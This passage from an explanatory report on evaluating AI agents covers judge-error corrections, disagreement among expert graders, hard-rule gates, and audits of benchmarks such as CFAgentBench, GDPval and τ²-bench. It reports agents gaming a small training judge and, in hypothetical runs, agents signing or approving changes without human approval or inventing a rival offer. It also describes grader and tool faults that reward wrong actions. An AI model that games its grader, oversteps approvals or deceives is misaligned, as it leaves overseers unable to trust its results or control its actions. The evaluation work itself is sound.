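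Prediction-powered inference gives narrower intervals than Rogan–Gladen but requires a stronger assumption, that the human-graded runs are representative of the runs being scored. Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan–Gladen still works if the human-graded sample has a different proportion of good runs, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Why comparisons are harder

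That last condition often fails when an evaluator compares two agents. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested corrections on exam questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its Youden's $J$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that guesses) was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

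| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing one set of error rates gave a worse result than no correction. This method divides the judge's raw difference by $J$, and $-12.7/0.38$ is about −33, so it magnified an existing error. PPI++ put the right model ahead but tripled its lead.

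Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or the difference is large. An evaluator comparing two shop agents should therefore have people grade a sample of each agent's logs. Grading only the cheaper or older agent's logs to save work could lead the evaluator to rank the two confidently in the wrong order.

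### Training against the judge

Error rates can also change when developers use the judge's grades to train an agent. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models to earn high grades from a small judge and also graded them with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the training judge graded without reasoning first, the models learned to earn high grades from it, but their grades from the larger model fell very low. Judges that reasoned first produced better models at their peak, but those models' grades from the larger model eventually fell too. The training judges had only 1.7 billion parameters, so a stronger judge may be harder to exploit.

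A correction based on logs from before the training may miss this. Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 80% to 50% because the agent has learned which mistakes the judge overlooks. If the judge now passes 85% of runs, a correction using the old error rates gives a true pass rate of 87%, when the new rates would give 78%. To detect the change, people need to grade new logs after the training.

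Training doesn't always have this effect. Chuang and colleagues trained an agent on successful runs selected by their judge, and its score rose from 66% to 77%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the agent instead, the score rose from 54% to 72%, so the improvement was not limited to the original judge's scores. Human grades would be stronger evidence, because the two judge models may share a weakness.

### When the experts disagree

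All these corrections treat the human grade as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that experts agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements. Without either, a judge doesn't have a single sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose two supervisors grade whether the shop's agent was "warm". Compared with the lenient supervisor, the judge has the error rates used earlier, so its 70% pass rate becomes 67%. The strict supervisor passes fewer runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 56% relative to those grades. The same 70% then becomes

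$$\frac{0.70+0.56-1}{0.96+0.56-1}=\frac{0.26}{0.52}=0.50$$

Both calculations are correct. They estimate how often each supervisor would approve, and grading more runs would only make the two answers more precise.

Closer reading would fix some disagreements between raters, but others come from ambiguity in the question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how the rater interprets the instructions. This can happen with ratings of helpfulness, toxic language, and even factuality. Physicians also disagreed on more than a fifth of the HealthBench verdicts.

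A majority vote produces one label per run, but the label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or nearly tied. The evaluator could instead estimate the average share of experts who would approve a run, by having randomly chosen experts grade a random sample of runs and applying prediction-powered inference. This average is well defined, but 60% could mean that experts split 60-40 on every run or that they unanimously approve 60% of runs and reject the rest. For readers to distinguish these cases, several experts have to grade the same runs, and the evaluator has to publish how often they disagreed.

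## How can these methods be combined for one task?

Most jobs that a company would give an agent have some requirements that a program can check and others that an expert must check. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for design software and asks an agent to renew the contract. The finance director must approve the final terms before the agent signs. Company policy lets the agent make "reasonable" concessions, such as a longer contract, in return for a lower price. In the test, a language model plays the vendor, whose lowest acceptable price is $80,000. Switching to a rival product would cost the company $110,000 a year, so it should pay no more than that.

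### Ten requirements

The evaluator first lists what a good renewal requires and only then looks for a way to measure each item:

| | Requirement | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The director approves before the agent signs | Formal check | Order of events in the log |
| 2 | The signed contract is the one the director approved | Formal check | Comparison of the two files |
| 3 | The price is at most $110,000 | Formal check | Signed contract |
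| 4 | The price is low | Quantity | Company's share of the surplus |
| 5 | The agent finishes in good time | Quantity | Days left on the old contract |
| 6 | The agent tells the vendor no lies | Judge with human audit | Messages and the company's records |
| 7 | The summary for the director is accurate | Judge with human audit | Summary and contract |
| 8 | The agent's review finds the harmful terms | Expert panel | Review, with some planted clauses |
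| 9 | The concessions are reasonable | Expert panel | Policy and final terms |
| 10 | The vendor stays willing to help next year | Unscored remainder | None |

The first requirement, that the agent not sign before getting approval, is the rule $\neg\,\text{sign}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{approve}$. An agent that got approval for one draft and signed another would still satisfy this rule, so the second check compares the files. For the fourth requirement, a price of $89,000 gives the company $21,000 of the $30,000 surplus, or 70%.

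Some items could be checked with a different method. For example, if the company defined "reasonable" as at most two extra years, a program could check requirement 9. That would make the verdicts repeatable, but a one-year extension on terrible terms would pass.

### Why hard rules should be gates

Suppose each of the nine measured items gets a score from 0 to 1. In run A, the agent gets an excellent price but signs an hour before the director approves. In run B, it waits for approval but otherwise does a mediocre job.

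| Requirement | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval before signing | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Approved text | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Price limit | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Share of surplus | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5. Time | 1 | 0.8 |
| 6. Honesty | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Summary | 1 | 0.9 |
| 8. Review | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 9. Concessions | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **0.86** | **0.82** |

The average ranks the run with the unauthorized signature first. Giving approval a weight above 1.3 would reverse the order of these two runs, but other pairs would need a larger weight. Only a weight above 8 guarantees that no unapproved run outranks an approved one, because the other eight items can add up to 8 points. Even then, an otherwise perfect run without approval would score almost 0.5. Averaging over many runs makes the problem even harder to see, because with equal weights, an agent that signs without approval in one run out of ten loses only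 about 0.01 from its average score.

A gate avoids this by failing any run that breaks the rule, whatever its other scores. The evaluator then reports how many runs passed the gates and the quality of those runs.

Benchmarks differ on whether a strong answer can offset a serious error. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which covers finance and law, uses a weighted total, as HealthBench does, so an answer can make up for harmful advice with points earned elsewhere. In the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, a material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces a submission's score on the main measure to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

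The choice can change the results greatly. On *GDP.pdf*, a Surge AI test with 100 tasks based on professional documents, GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 25% of tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, a separate implementation, Gemini 4 Neon leads with 33.4% on the all-criteria measure. Requiring an agent to meet every criterion seems too strict for most purposes, because a missing detail then counts as much as a wrong figure.

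Gates also need reliable checks, because false alarms add up across gates just as labelling errors do across the steps of a log. In the renewal, a lie to the vendor may be serious enough to fail the run, but a person should first confirm that the agent lied.

### Reporting a disputed item and the unscored remainder

Suppose five procurement managers judge the agent's concessions in 100 runs. All five accept them in 62 runs and reject them in 14, and the managers disagree about the other 24. The evaluator can report that the concessions were reasonable in 62% to 86% of runs, depending on whether all five managers must accept them or at least one.

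Each end of this range has its own sampling error of seven to ten percentage points. More runs would reduce that error, but the gap between the ends would remain until the company clarified its policy, so the range isn't a confidence interval. Adding managers to the panel would usually widen the gap, because a larger panel is less often unanimous. The evaluator should therefore fix the panel's size in advance.

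Evaluators can sometimes rank two agents even when their score ranges overlap. If a second agent scores 70% to 90% with the same panel, it is ahead on both the strict standard (70% against 62%) and the lenient one (90% against 86%), leaving sampling error aside. If it scores 70% to 78%, it leads on the strict standard but trails on the lenient one, and the evaluator should report that instead of choosing a winner.

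A report on the first agent might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Result in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Gates (1–3) | 97 runs passed, and three signed before approval |
| Share of surplus | Median 58% |
| Time left | Median 12 days |
| No lies to the vendor | 91% of runs, ±5 points after correcting for the judge's errors |
| Accurate summary | 94% of runs, ±4 points after the same correction |
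| Review of terms | Found 68% of the planted clauses, and the panel accepted 80% of its other comments |
| Reasonable concessions | 62% to 86%, depending on the standard |
| **Not measured** | Whether the vendor will be as helpful next year, and whether the company should have switched products instead |

The last row belongs in the same table as the scores, because readers may never see a limitations section twenty pages later. It shouldn't be summarized as a proportion, such as "nine of ten requirements measured." That suggests little is missing, but a vendor that feels cheated could take back the whole saving at the next renewal. The evaluator can instead say how each missing item could be measured, in this case by surveying the people who played the vendor or running a second negotiation with the same counterpart.

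The question about switching products wasn't among the ten requirements. An evaluator might think of a question like this only after reading some logs, and could then record it in a row for unmeasured items.

### CFAgentBench and the choice of tasks

Srivastava's *CFAgentBench* (2026) combines several kinds of check in one grader. It tests agents on the finances of a construction company, using 35 simulated applications for accounting, payroll, banking and similar work. The grader has these parts:

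- It compares the applications' data before and after the run with the changes the agent should have made. This is the main check for about 90% of tasks.
- It looks for forbidden changes, such as an accounting entry that nobody requested.
- It searches the agent's reply for required text.
- It can check for a particular tool call when the final data leaves the agent's intention unclear.
- It can ask a judge model to grade the quality of written replies, such as an email about contract changes.

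One of Srivastava's examples shows why the forbidden changes have to work as a gate. The agent must record a $101,700 change to a building project and leave it for the project manager to approve. The partial-credit weights are 0.5 for classifying the change correctly, 0.3 for its effect on the contract and budget, and 0.2 for leaving it pending. An agent that approved the change itself but did everything else correctly would earn 0.8 in partial credit, but the run fails because approving the change is on the forbidden list.

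A similar rule covers payments, payroll, electronic signatures and official filings. The agent must prepare these steps for a human, and it fails the task if it executes even a correct payment. The paper is inconsistent about whether the agent may call a payment tool that only stages the payment. In the main text, an agent that does this passes, but the appendix says that calling the tool fails the task. An evaluator of the contract renewal would likewise have to decide whether an agent may call a signature tool to prepare the signature before testing an agent that does so and waits.

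The published results come from 40 tasks, all graded by the first three checks, without the tool-call check or the judge model. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest single-attempt success rate of three older open-weight models, at 67%, but it succeeded in all five attempts on only 38% of tasks.

Those 40 tasks come from a collection of 1,014 task descriptions, and an extension brings the number with working graders to 54. To enter the suite, a task needs a reference solution that the grader scores as perfect. This is a sensible way to test the grader, but it favors tasks with one known answer, such as assigning an invoice to the right account. A reference solution for the contract renewal would have to set the vendor's replies in advance and specify a single correct deal. The easiest way to admit the task would be to drop the bargaining, the review and the concessions, which would leave a test of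 whether the agent obtained approval and filed the right document.

A task can also remain in the collection while its hardest part goes ungraded. In the full collection, 458 descriptions involve reports the agent writes, such as memos and lists of exceptions. The grader checks these against expected data and required text, so a memo can pass by stating the right classification even if its explanation would mislead a reader.

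An evaluator can limit this bias by sampling tasks from a company's actual work before deciding how to grade them. The evaluator can then report how many tasks had no adequate grader. Srivastava discloses the gap between 40 and 1,014, so readers can see that the scores cover a small part of the job that is unusually easy to check.

### Comparing finished work

Expert comparison can be used for tasks that have no single correct answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. An expert from the same occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, and ranks the pieces. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

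Expert review captures qualities that a path check can't. Suppose two agents open the same contract and each write the director a memo about it. Their logs may contain the same symbols, but a lawyer can see that only one memo explains why an automatic price increase matters. The lawyer can also penalize an error that no rubric covers.

In the first results, experts rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the human's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that by April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. OpenAI has since developed a second, internal version with longer projects from fields such as consulting and finance. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on that version.

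These figures depend on graders who do not always agree. Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with them on 66%. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in about 23% of their ratings.

A win rate also counts every loss the same. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. Since the model lost at most about 61% of comparisons, that is just under 2% of all its work. A company might accept many slightly weaker memos but not a catastrophic error in one of every 50 or 60 tasks, so blind comparison needs to be combined with gates.

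Presentation may also affect the verdicts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons for plain text but 48% for slides, and suggests that attractive layouts influenced the experts. That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations. The comparison also wasn't always blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

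The finished work also shows little about how the agent produced it. An expert comparing two signed contracts can't tell whether the director approved them first or whether the agent invented a rival offer to get the price. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people, and it gives agents only one attempt. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives revising a legal brief after client feedback as an example of work the benchmark doesn't cover.

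GDPval's prompts supply the context that a professional would often have to find. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. GDPx, a test that SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, leaves more of this work to the agent. In its finance example, the agent has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. The best model scored 12% on the whole test, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

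For the contract renewal, blind comparison would suit the review and the summary. The evaluator could remove runs that failed a gate, then ask lawyers to compare the remaining reviews with one by a human colleague.

### Auditing the evaluator

Many parts of a combined evaluation can be wrong, including the formal checks. τ²-bench's airline tasks needed corrections, and two 2026 audits found that such faults are common.

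Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read the logs of 496 runs from four tests of tool use. The experts decided whether the agent had achieved the user's goal and compared their decision with the official verdict. They disagreed with 92 verdicts, or 18.5%:

| Benchmark | Main grader | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Final database and text checks | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
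| BFCL v4 | Tool calls and final state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge model | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge model | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The formal checks were wrong in 16% of runs and the judge models in 22%, although the tasks differed. The review took 89 hours in total, or 10.8 minutes per run. If all three experts read every log, each spent less than four minutes per log on average, so they may have missed some errors.

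In one τ²-bench run, the customer canceled two flight reservations and asked what the others cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check required the text "1628", a total that included the canceled flights. The paper calls this a retail task, although it involves flights. In another run, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either return. The agent passed because the expected database was also unchanged.

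The τ²-bench checks wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three, so the overall score was only about 4.5 percentage points too low. The errors still matter to a developer who uses individual verdicts to find out what the agent did wrong.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also repeated the whole LiveMCPBench test 23 times with the same setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two runs of the same agent would therefore differ by at least 7.6 points about a third of the time. Part of this variation comes from the agent and part from the grader, which writes new criteria for every run.

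The Tool-Veritas benchmark applies formal gates first. A judge model then grades only what the gates can't, and it can't overrule a failed gate. Experts agreed with 95.5% of the benchmark's verdicts, and all 19 disagreements were over runs that it had failed too strictly. But 348 of the 420 runs passed the gates and 346 passed overall, so the judge changed only two verdicts. The agreement rate therefore supports the gates but provides almost no evidence about the judge's accuracy.

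In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) examined the simulated tools instead of the verdicts. They turned each tool's description into conditions that a program could test. Where possible, the program called the tool in a fresh environment and compared the data before and after. They then confirmed suspected faults by reading the code. They found seven defects among 34 tools in four benchmarks, and one faulty grading method.

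The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the environment reports success without changing anything. The grader uses that message as evidence that the change happened. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but the agent is not told. The published success rate for such tasks therefore measures how often the agent sent the right request.

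In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the description of a tool for adding mobile data says the phone line must be active, but someone had disabled that check in the code. The tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs that used the fault. The benchmark rewarded all of them, but failed them all after the researchers repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, and the experiment doesn't show how often agents do.

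In AgentDojo, a security benchmark, at least five of the 25 tools that change data don't match their descriptions. The true number could be higher, because the checking program detected only 11 of 51 faults that the researchers had deliberately added to real tools. It also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like faults. People found seven of the eight main problems by reading code, so a clean result from the program is weak evidence that a tool works.

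The way agents call tools can also distort scores. An early version of CFAgentBench required agents to call every tool through one general function. One model adapted, but another called the tools by their own names and scored near zero. The gap between their scores disappeared when Srivastava let agents call each tool directly.

An evaluator of the contract renewal could check for all these faults before testing any agent. An agent that does nothing would pass requirements 1 and 3, because it never signs too early or pays too much, so requirement 2 must fail any run with no signed contract. The evaluator should also write one bad run for each requirement, including one in which the agent signs an altered draft, and confirm that the right check fails it. The signing tool needs its own test, because a tool that reports success without storing the document could make the file comparison fail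 every honest agent. Once real runs exist, people should read a random sample of both passes and failures.
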